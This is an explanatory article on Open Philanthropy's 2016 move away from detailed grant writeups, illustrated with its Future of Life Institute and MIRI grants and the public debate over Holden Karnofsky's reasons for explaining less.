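# Open Philanthropy's move from detailed grant reasoning to brief grant summaries

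## What Open Philanthropy published before 2016 and what it changed

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a San Francisco organisation that finds and recommends grants for wealthy donors. It is one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on the risks of advanced AI. In its early years it published a detailed writeup of most of its grants, a public page that gave the case for the grant, the doubts about it, the budget and the plans for follow-up. In September 2016 it stopped doing this by default. Many of its later grants, including some worth several million dollars, have only a grant summary, which gives the recipient, amount and purpose in about a paragraph, with little or no reasoning. Critics have objected in particular to how little it explained its AI grants.

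### From GiveWell to Good Ventures

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend evidence-backed charities to donors. Karnofsky wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017) that GiveWell set up an arm called GiveWell Labs in 2011 that could consider any kind of giving in any sector. It partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated legally from GiveWell on 1 June 2017.

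Karnofsky led it as chief executive and later shared the post with Alexander Berger. He helped run the organisation until July 2023, then worked there on AI strategy, and left on 29 April 2024, as Berger announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024). The organisation took its new name a year and a half later, when its work for other donors had begun to grow. For most of its history, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its staff had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

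What an adviser needs to publish depends on who receives the advice. GiveWell advises strangers, who cannot sit in on its analysts' meetings and must rely mostly on its published reasoning. It therefore looks for grants whose merits it can demonstrate with public, checkable information, and in *Our Approach to Transparency* it commits to publishing a page for every grant it recommends, so that readers can assess and criticise the reasoning. Open Philanthropy's donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, did not need a web page for this. Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that a grant counted as recommended in 2016 only once he and Tuna had both approved it, so one of the two donors was already involved in the decision. Anything Open Philanthropy published was for other philanthropists who might learn from it, or critics who might find mistakes in it.

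Open Philanthropy began with GiveWell's standard of transparency. In *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky promised that interested people could read why GiveWell's new arm had made its decisions and judge for themselves, "with as little need as possible to have trust in us". He planned to publish a full list of the proposals under consideration and, for those that reached a deep investigation, the materials collected and notes on strengths and weaknesses. When the project was renamed, he wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014) that "Open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the work, and he called the second meaning "transparency". In Camarena's *Transparency Chat*, an interview for a foundation-transparency project, GiveWell analyst Eliza Scheffler promised reports on the grants and detailed follow-up on their results.

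### How a detailed writeup came about

Open Philanthropy wrote the case for its grants itself, while many foundations ask applicants to write it. Helen Toner described the process in *Our Grantmaking So Far* in February 2016, when she managed it. A grant investigator, usually a programme officer responsible for one cause, first gathered rough answers about what the money would pay for, who else might provide it, what could go wrong, and how the grantee felt about sharing information publicly. The investigator then had to get the team's agreement to express "strong interest" before the grantee put in much more time. The two sides then settled the details, and senior staff signed off on the recommendation. Toner argued that funders should write the descriptions of their own grants because grantees otherwise spend a lot of time tailoring documents to different funders.

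Originally, the programme officer wrote a single document to recommend the grant internally and explain it to the public, so the public page was close to the argument that had persuaded the decision-makers. By September 2016, Open Philanthropy had split the two tasks, and other staff wrote the public version.

Publishing such a document was slow. In *Challenges of Transparency* (2014), Karnofsky wrote that most public pages went through a "vet", in which a colleague who had not worked on the page checked that each statement had adequate support. Grantees had ample opportunity to comment and could withdraw non-public information at any point. Some writeups took weeks or months of negotiation, and Karnofsky was reluctant to publish one that made a grantee highly uncomfortable. The published pages gave Open Philanthropy's real doubts, but grantees had usually had a chance to soften the wording.

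The pages were also published late. Karnofsky's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (September 2015) repeated an earlier admission that public content was well behind private investigations. It reported some progress, partly through attempts to pass the writing to more junior staff. In April 2016, his *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reported that grant writeups were appearing fairly consistently within a few months of the recommendation.

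### The Future of Life Institute grant

Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a research and outreach group concerned with global catastrophic risks, is a good example of the old practice. In January 2015 Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited proposals for a first round worth about $6 million and drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the round could fund all the proposals the review panel judged strongest, and 37 projects received money.

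Open Philanthropy described the decision step by step on its rationale page. Howie Lempel, the programme officer, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, one of the outside AI researchers Open Philanthropy relied on as technical advisors. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and in late June its representatives attended the panel meeting that decided the awards.

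A section on "room for more funding" covered whether Open Philanthropy's money would change anything. Musk's contribution was capped, and FLI had to spread it evenly over three years at $2 million a year. Many applicants wanted money for only one or two years, and if FLI had funded any of them, it could not have spent the round's whole budget. Open Philanthropy's money removed that obstacle. The organization thought some of the projects would probably have found other funders if FLI had turned them down, and explained why this did not worry it much.

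Several of the reservations concerned the grantee, FLI, whose staff had reviewed the page before publication. FLI was raising money from Open Philanthropy while also helping it judge the proposals, which Open Philanthropy thought sometimes hindered frank communication. The first round had significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's information had implied. FLI had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this advice was part of the reason some strong proposals were withdrawn and deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, was poorly represented, though it had not been able to ask the applicants who withdrew. It blamed itself for a misunderstanding with FLI over the timing of the public announcement. It thought the largest risk was that the research might not help.

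GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the version published on GiveWell's site in August 2015, also had a section on personal ties. Many people working on AI risk belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and so did some of the staff. One applicant was a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff members. Two of the proposals came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's former executive director had become a GiveWell research analyst, and its current one shared a house with two other staff members. An outsider could hardly have learned about these ties from just the grantee's name and the grant amount.

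Open Philanthropy had promised to report on how the projects went, and did so on a later page written a year and a half into them, around the start of 2017. The page gave the views of Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy as programme officer for AI. Dewey thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. Open Philanthropy would probably not have wanted to fund the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants had gone to people or groups within effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Dewey had not evaluated the projects in depth and held these views with low confidence.

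About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It was hard to tell how much difference the grant had made to these projects, since FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other awards. The staff also worried more than before about researchers applying the AI safety label to work they would have done anyway. Lempel believed that taking part had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it. Within months of the grant, Karnofsky had similarly said in public that the staff could have investigated less and still recommended it.

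The page mostly left out the names of individual projects to avoid damaging reputations, so readers could learn that two of the eight marginal projects had disappointed, but not which two.

### Grants that already went unexplained

Open Philanthropy never wrote about every grant in detail. For any grant it decided not to cover this way, it linked to a standing page that gave two reasons for such decisions. First, clear writing takes a lot of staff time, and on some grants Open Philanthropy could save that time without losing much of what it wanted from transparency. Second, other factors sometimes made it prefer to say little, such as a grantee's discomfort with what it would want to publish.

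Open Philanthropy saw a benefit in being able to leave such a grant unexplained without the omission "standing out as extremely unusual", as it would if every other grant had a long page. Even so, it expected to use the exception only occasionally. A reader who found a page with little explanation could follow the link to the general policy, but it wouldn't show which of the two grounds applied.

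### The rule of 16 September 2016

In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had "stopped the practice of writing in detail about every grant that we make". It would still write in detail about many grants, choosing those that were especially representative of its thinking and strategy or that seemed interesting or helpful to discuss. Staff would judge which grants qualified, and Karnofsky set no minimum number of writeups and no grant size above which one was compulsory.

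Most other grants would get an entry in the public database with the date, amount and recipient, and a link to the relevant focus area so that people could see which broader goals the grant supported.

A few grants would not appear even in the database, at least at first. Karnofsky explained that the bare facts of a grant could be sensitive. For example, they might reveal tactics on a contested issue to opponents, invite serious misunderstandings that would take long and difficult explanations to correct, or expose staff to harassment. Open Philanthropy would generally delay publishing such grants "until and unless" it had settled on a good way to communicate about them, so it might never publish some of them. Karnofsky expected these cases to be rare. A footnote added that some grants were outside the scope of the database, such as those where staff advised Good Ventures on giving beyond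 Open Philanthropy's own focus areas.

Open Philanthropy planned to keep publishing focus area pages, which gave the basic justification and strategy for each cause, and annual reviews of its work and plans. It would also continue to blog about important changes in its thinking and to publish notes from conversations when they seemed useful and the other person agreed, although programme officers tended not to publish their talks with close contacts. It would share further information privately with people it trusted to keep it confidential. Karnofsky believed Open Philanthropy would still publish far more than other funders did.

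Open Philanthropy had also been using the word "transparency" less, because it suggested that the organization would explain everything. Karnofsky now preferred "openness" and "information sharing". He presented the post mainly as marking a conceptual change that had happened gradually over several years. The accompanying actions were, for the time being, "relatively minor".

The changes took effect as the grantmaking was growing fast. Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, up from under $20 million the year before, and about $11 million of the 2016 total went to work on AI. In March 2017 Toner added a note to her account of the process, describing the rule then in use. Almost all grants got basic information in the database, and a longer writeup was more likely if a grant was larger or if staff expected it to be more controversial or more interesting to readers.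 Karnofsky had not included size or controversy in the criteria he listed in September.

FLI's 2016 and 2017 grants can be compared directly because each provided $100,000 in general support, money a grantee may spend on any of its work. For the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* listed FLI's planned activities and their costs. Open Philanthropy doubted that FLI's news operation would improve press coverage and thought its nuclear weapons divestment campaign was unlikely to achieve significant change. It also acknowledged that FLI could probably have raised most or all of the money elsewhere, and it listed questions to ask over the following year. For the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy published a short paragraph describing FLI and explaining that the money would mainly help it run another call for research proposals. According to a note above the paragraph,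 the grant investigator, Nick Beckstead, had reviewed the page but had not written it.

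## The MIRI grants from 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended four general support grants to MIRI, worth $14.6 million in total. MIRI announced the first, for $500,000, on 6 September 2016, ten days before Karnofsky ended the default of writing about every grant in detail. Open Philanthropy explained that grant in about 4,100 words and the fourth, which was fifteen times as large, in about 120 words.

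### The review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy wrote about the first grant at length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and because it expected donors to want a frank assessment. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its research. Most of that research belonged to a programme called Agent Foundations. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the programme's aim as learning how to design systems that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. In practice, researchers studied idealised reasoners mathematically, asking, for example, how to assign probabilities to statements that would take too long to prove.

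MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, partly to learn what an additional researcher would contribute and partly to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisors, might have done with MIRI. Each of the four written papers was reviewed by two of the four advisors (Christiano, Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt), and seven computer science professors and one graduate student acted as external reviewers. The fifth result, on a method called logical induction, was still unwritten and confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Dewey, who were its only reviewers. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. At the end, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to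 discuss their impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations. It also tentatively concluded that the programme had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisors largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly. Open Philanthropy compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

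Readers can compare this summary with nine of the reviews, which cover the three finished papers and appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The reviewers were most impressed by a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had written software for reasoning about a formal logic within that same logic. Its external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Another paper was about predicting the results of long computations. One external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and found gaps in the proofs.

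The reviews show more clearly than the summary that technical difficulty and relevance to safety were separate matters. One advisor thought the Fallenstein and Kumar paper was about as promising for safety as the proposals in FLI's grant competition. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was still "really unexcited" about it as safety research, because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proving theorems.

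### MIRI's predictions and its reply

MIRI had warned that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to talk with its researchers. Nate Soares, then its executive director, had also sent Beckstead numerical predictions, which he later published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016). He gave the paper on slow computations an 8% chance of a "good" from external reviewers, and the Fallenstein and Kumar paper 10%. He had also counted two of the reviewed papers as a single result. He thought the fifth item on his list was the most likely to impress the reviewers, but that paper was not sent to them.

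If MIRI's warning was right, the bad reviews were only weak evidence against its research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem but saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having. The Fallenstein and Kumar paper is some evidence that the reviewers could recognise good work. Its external reviewer found it difficult, original and worth continuing, even though it hardly mentioned AI safety. But that reviewer was judging a finished piece of engineering, while MIRI valued the weaker papers mainly for what they might lead to.

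Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither of the two weaker papers was compelling on its own, but said they were interesting because of how they related to each other. Both were about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. One paper's method respected logical relationships, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. The other's learned from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of pi it would assign equal probabilities to a distant digit being 3 or 5. The simple ways of doing each turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, but said that logical induction made it more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction.

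Soares thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI act in people's interests without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He expected this to be much harder than the advisors did. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of AI came first.

### From a poor review to $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of the review, but it still chose to give MIRI some money, for reasons that mostly had little to do with the papers.

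Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, so Open Philanthropy accepted that he might understand the work better. It expected MIRI to bring more researchers into a small field without drawing many away from leading AI labs. MIRI had just begun a second research agenda, closer to mainstream machine learning, which the review had not covered in depth because little of the work existed yet. MIRI had also written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. Open Philanthropy intended a small part of the money as thanks for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

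These are reasons for giving MIRI something, and the review was a reason for giving it less than $1.5 million a year, but neither determined an exact amount. Open Philanthropy said it could see a case for any figure between $0 and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", and expected to give similar sums to strong academic researchers, though not the very strongest. MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year. A reader who thought the right figure was zero or $1.5 million could see which of the reasons they disagreed with.

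Open Philanthropy also described what would change its mind. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year. After two years, it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth. To renew again, it would likely need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research it had reviewed, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### One favourable review in 2017

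In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as interested in AI safety and considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisors and by the machine learning community generally. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

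Open Philanthropy would not generally offer any lab a comparable grant on the basis of this one opinion alone, and its advisors' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. But it was now much more convinced that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. Together with the reasons from 2016, that was enough for a larger grant. Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

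Readers could follow this argument and study logical induction themselves, but they had to take the reviewer's standing and enthusiasm on trust, because the grant page included neither the reviewer's name nor the text of the review. They also couldn't tell how many researchers Open Philanthropy had approached before finding one this enthusiastic. One out of two would be much stronger evidence than one out of twenty. Open Philanthropy had published unsigned reviews the year before, so a wish for anonymity need not have kept this one private, though the researcher may have had other reasons to refuse publication.

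### The committee's grants of 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. It lists some planned activities, such as workshops and internships. It gives one sentence of reasoning: Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past writeups, and had set the amount using the "aggregated judgments" of a committee. In 2020 Open Philanthropy repeated this sentence word for word for a grant of $7,703,750.

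The committee was an experiment in setting the size of grants to some of the largest grantees in effective altruism. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members were staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organisations. They read the grantees' submissions and met to discuss them. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, and could choose to save some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes, which it preferred to a majority or consensus decision because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement.

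An averaged figure is hard to explain, even for the people who voted. If one member allots a grantee $4 million and another $12 million, the grant is $8 million, which neither proposed. Each vote also depends on the size of the budget and on the other grantees competing for it. Open Philanthropy did not give those details for the MIRI grants, and it did not name the committee's members on the page describing how they worked.

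Open Philanthropy said it had set up the committee because it found it hard to decide how much each organisation should get, and especially hard to understand their strengths and weaknesses well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their funding it provided. It also believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations of these organisations "have been deeper than is actually the case", and hoped that explaining its limits would correct this. A donor who remembered the 2016 review of MIRI could easily have assumed that similar work lay behind the much larger grants that followed. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the committee's role to two of its grantmaking teams.

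| Year | Amount | Period | Approximate length of page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | 4,100 words |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | 450 words |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | 165 words |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | 120 words |

The counts include notices about who wrote and reviewed each page but leave out the 2016 list of sources. Without the notices, the 2020 page has about 90 words.

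The renewal writeups would have been shorter anyway, because MIRI didn't need to be introduced four times. But the older writeups don't explain the later amounts. In 2016 the pros and cons had supported anything up to $1.5 million a year. The 2020 grant alone came to about $3.9 million a year, and Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the difference beyond the committee's votes. MIRI had grown a great deal in the meantime, which may explain most of the increase. Neither of the later pages mentioned the deeper reassessment that Open Philanthropy had expected to make after two years.

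MIRI published some of the missing facts itself. It announced that the 2020 grant covered two years and, with the rest of the 2019 money, would pay for roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. MIRI later added that Open Philanthropy had dropped the partnership and that other funders had covered Delo's share.

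### The detail promised in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to write more about how it had evaluated Agent Foundations and add this to the grant page. The plan was still mentioned on the page in April 2024. Dewey partly fulfilled it in 2017, before the second grant, by publishing his own long assessment separately from the page.

Dewey started with about a 20% chance that this kind of research, once mature, would significantly help people build safe advanced AI. He knew of no case in which anyone had used such complete mathematical descriptions to design or fix a real AI system, and the approach had won fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising. He then halved the figure to about 10% because he thought it more promising to train AI to reason from human examples and feedback, which would leave less for MIRI's approach to add.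 He still wanted somebody to do the research, since other funders were likely to neglect it, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

Readers learned far more about relevance from this than from the grant page, but fairly little about how much progress MIRI had made. It was also Dewey's own view. He reported that colleagues and advisors had disagreed with parts of it, and he thought some of it was very likely wrong.

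### What became of the research

By the time of the later grants, MIRI had shifted its main effort away from the research that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that its focus on Agent Foundations began in 2013 and that between 2017 and 2020 it had concentrated on new research that involved much more engineering. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on this new research. In a passage quoted there, Soares said that the new directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus.

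That was the same year as the $7.7 million grant. Risky research often fails, and this failure doesn't show that the grant was a mistake. But Open Philanthropy had not mentioned the new directions on either of the last two pages, so people who relied on those pages would not have known what most of MIRI's researchers were working on or why Open Philanthropy thought it was worth funding.

The 2016 page is still useful for checking Open Philanthropy's judgement. The advisors' view about deep learning covered the 20 years to 2036, and events so far have moved towards the case that worried them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe AI agents, all products of deep learning, that could already automate hours of programming work in 2025. It is harder to tell whether Agent Foundations has helped. MIRI has since moved most of its effort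 away from technical research. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, explained that MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. That was a judgement about the whole field and the time left, so it doesn't show that the advisors were right about Agent Foundations. One MIRI employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI.

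In 2016 Open Philanthropy also had reservations about how MIRI communicated. It thought MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and feared more harm of this kind. Communications are now among MIRI's top priorities. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. By Yudkowsky and colleagues' own account it was an instant bestseller, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among those who praised it.

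## Karnofsky's reasons for explaining less, and the answers to them

At first, Karnofsky criticized foundations for keeping their reasoning to themselves. In December 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he wrote in its *Transparency, measurement, humility* that he saw in them "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He argued that choosing where to give involved so many judgement calls that even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside perspectives.

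Some readers disagreed in the comments. One thought that a call for public input would overwhelm Gates with fraudulent, ignorant and greedy responses, and that finding the good advice probably wouldn't be worth the effort. Another pointed out that Gates already consulted advisory boards, staff and experts. Karnofsky admitted Gates was a bad example. He also admitted he had overstated the importance of feedback, since secrecy at foundations also kept other donors from learning from them.

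In 2013 Karnofsky told Luke Muehlhauser, in *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, that writing took up perhaps half of GiveWell's research time. He said he would want to spend almost as long on it even if no outsider could read the results, because writing exposed weak points, which staff then researched further, and left a record for new employees.

A year later, in *Challenges of Transparency*, Karnofsky said he no longer found it puzzling that foundations published so little. A careless page could damage GiveWell's reputation, and almost anything it wrote about its own results was also about another organisation. Few funders worked this way, so senior staff had to explain to grantees what GiveWell meant to publish. He thought the same openness would take far less effort if it were even moderately common. He still believed the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and called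 transparency a "costly but essential goal". But he would seriously consider dropping the emphasis on it if he came to believe that doing so would do more good.

In September 2016 he largely did so for Open Philanthropy, though not for GiveWell. His case had five parts:

1. The reasons behind its decisions had become too expensive to share in full.
2. Public readers rarely supplied useful criticism.
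3. Publishing carried risks.
4. Public pages now took extra staff and no longer served as internal records.
5. Writing about the big picture would keep essentially all the benefits he cared about.

He returned to the subject the following February in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Readers replied over the next few weeks, and one of the most critical was Vipul Naik, who kept public lists of donations and had recently quoted the 2007 passage about arrogance.

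### The cost of sharing the reasons

Open Philanthropy had hired specialists and come to rely on outside experts such as its technical advisors on AI. As a result, Karnofsky wrote in 2016, the gap was growing rapidly between the reasons staff had for their beliefs and the reasons they could publish with reasonable effort. Earlier that year he had written two blog posts on why AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists. The posts took him more than 70 hours, plus time from many other people, but gave only a broad outline of views that rested on many long conversations with experts.

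Open Philanthropy had partly chosen this problem by dropping GiveWell's requirement that public, checkable information be enough to make the case for a grant, which allowed it to consider riskier projects. In April 2016, its *Hits-based Giving* argued that philanthropists were well placed to support work that was "hard to justify to a wide audience". In a podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Karnofsky said that GiveWell looked for giving opportunities whose whole case it could spell out online, while Open Philanthropy often looked for ones that took a great deal of discussion, expertise and trust to understand.

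Naik thought Karnofsky should say more bluntly that spending millions of dollars was often easier than writing a clear explanation of why. On this view, the main difficulty lay with the writer, who might lack the time or not yet know clearly what to say. Karnofsky replied only that he had not meant to discuss who was to blame.

The 70 hours are good evidence that a full public case for working on AI risk would have taken a great deal of time, but weaker evidence that detailed grant pages would have. Those hours went into the case for a whole cause, which Open Philanthropy could make once and link to from every AI grant. A grant page also doesn't have to prove that the grant was right. GiveWell had for years labelled its guesses as guesses, and Karnofsky had explained in 2014 that this let it keep its credibility while sharing opinions it could not fully support. The 2017 page on MIRI was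 short, but it still gave the main reason for the larger grant, even though readers couldn't check it.

### Criticism from public readers

In his 2007 attack, Karnofsky had assumed that useful knowledge was widely spread and that nobody could predict who would have it. If so, a funder should show its reasoning to as many people as possible. By 2016 he no longer believed this. He wrote that Open Philanthropy received few helpful reactions from its general audience, because it couldn't make its full case to them, and relied for most criticism on the communities that knew each issue best.

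In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky wrote that after nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he was "hard-pressed" to think of cases where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed a view. The valuable criticism he received came from a fairly small group of people who followed the work closely and tended to have some relationship with the staff. Other feedback was often reasonable but familiar, or hard to understand. He accepted that his organisation might sometimes be wrong and its outside critics right.

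He also raised a less flattering possibility, that he had valued public discussion when he was an outsider desperate for information, and valued it less now that he was an insider who could usually get what he wanted privately. He thought this partly explained his change in attitude, but that his other reasons mattered more. One commenter was sceptical of any such account, because people commonly become less open to sharp changes of course as they gain influence, and give many different explanations for it. Karnofsky agreed that his views might harden and said he worried about it, but he doubted that public discussion would do much to prevent it.

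Some readers thought Karnofsky was counting the wrong people. One argued that publishing works as an advertisement, because some of the people who see it become engaged and well informed, and some of those form relationships with the staff. By the time they give their best criticism they are insiders, so a count of good comments from strangers leaves them out. Another reader said that public discussion will look useless almost by definition if everyone who cares enough to get in touch privately stops counting as the public.

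Karnofsky replied that this had happened in some cases. But he thought it was a reason to share enough to interest people who might help, not to explain everything. That is a fair answer to anyone who wanted every decision explained, but it leaves open how much to share. In the post itself, he had worried about how the next generation of informed critics would develop "if all substantive conversations are happening offline", and two readers said they shared the concern.

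The commenter who had described publishing as an advertisement also wondered whether outsiders knew that Open Philanthropy wanted their criticism. The commenter gave the example of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that invites anyone to apply through its website and reads every application. An ordinary investment firm that neglected its web form would get worse applications, and would be wrong to conclude that web forms don't work. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy had already published lists of questions and asked for help with them. He had also considered what he could have contributed if he had stayed in finance and read Open Philanthropy's work only occasionally, and concluded that it was unrealistic to expect many new ideas from people without a lot of context.

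Naik argued that the evidence covered only what GiveWell had published and how, and that there were other ways to be open. Programmers who put a project on GitHub automatically make its whole history public, and a funder could commit to a plan in advance or release its data in a form others could analyse. Poor results from one method therefore didn't show that openness in general had little value. Karnofsky agreed but said he had only been describing his own experience.

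One commenter sided with Karnofsky, saying that in their experience about 80% of the useful feedback came from 5% of the people who offered any, and that those people would eventually get in touch anyway.

These points all concern what Open Philanthropy gained from publishing, but the highest-rated reply was about what other people gained. Its writer said that academics publish to spread knowledge as well as to receive comments, and that as a funder becomes more expert, it has less to learn from readers while they have more to learn from it. Another reader said that Open Philanthropy's work had saved "months of time" repeating the research. A third said they always started with that work when looking into a new area and had avoided many dead ends. This reader added that Open Philanthropy might never see such benefits.

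Karnofsky replied that he still strongly preferred to publish material that seemed useful and had no significant downsides. He added that the material most likely to help people generally had "fairly limited overlap" with the material that posed the biggest risks.

Karnofsky had judged publishing by whether a stranger's comment had changed his mind, and these replies show that this test missed much of the value. He had conceded something similar in 2007, saying he had put too much weight on feedback and too little on helping other donors. But the readers were praising short investigations of possible causes, notes from conversations with experts, general reports on biological risks and one of Karnofsky's posts on AI, and none of them mentioned a grant page. Their experience is a good argument for publishing research but only a weak one for writing in detail about every grant.

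### The risks of publishing

Karnofsky's third reason was that publishing could do harm, especially in contested areas. It could help opponents, expose staff to harassment, and lead readers to misunderstand Open Philanthropy's views. Such misunderstandings could put off employees, partners and the experts whose criticism it most wanted. In AI, for example, some people might see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others as obsessed with technology and overconfident. Karnofsky thought it had largely managed these risks so far, but only by putting significant time and care into what it published.

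In 2017 he added that some people looked for things to quote in bad faith, and that many others never corrected the first impression they got from such quotes. By contrast, he said he would like to see more honest criticism. If accurate criticism hurt Open Philanthropy's reputation among fair-minded people, he would by default consider the damage deserved.

Naik complained that Karnofsky kept referring to the downsides of public discussion without giving any example of harm. Karnofsky admitted that it had done Open Philanthropy little harm so far, but he was concerned about harm that might still come. Naik also thought Karnofsky had biased the argument by defining public discourse to exclude fundraising and promotion, which left mostly the bad effects on reputation. Karnofsky said the definition did not exclude benefits to reputation. He believed that Open Philanthropy's public writing had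 helped its reputation overall, and that less careful writing would have hurt it.

If the care was working, one would expect a clean record, so the lack of examples doesn't show that the risks were imaginary. But outsiders had only Karnofsky's word for how large they were. The reasons also apply much more to some grants than to others. Opponents of a campaign to change a law would like to read its plans, but it is harder to see who would use a description of mathematical research against MIRI. A short grant page does little to keep Open Philanthropy from looking alarmist about AI, since it still shows that the organization is paying for work on AI risk. It may even make misunderstandings more likely. The long 2016 page on MIRI made clear that Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about the research, while someone who saw only the $7.7 million on the 2020 page could easily have taken it as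 a strong endorsement.

### The extra work of a public page

Karnofsky said that handing the public writeups to other staff gave programme officers more time for their main work and made the process more efficient overall. But each public page now needed an extra layer of staff, and the pages no longer helped Open Philanthropy document and track its own thinking, because internal writeups did that.

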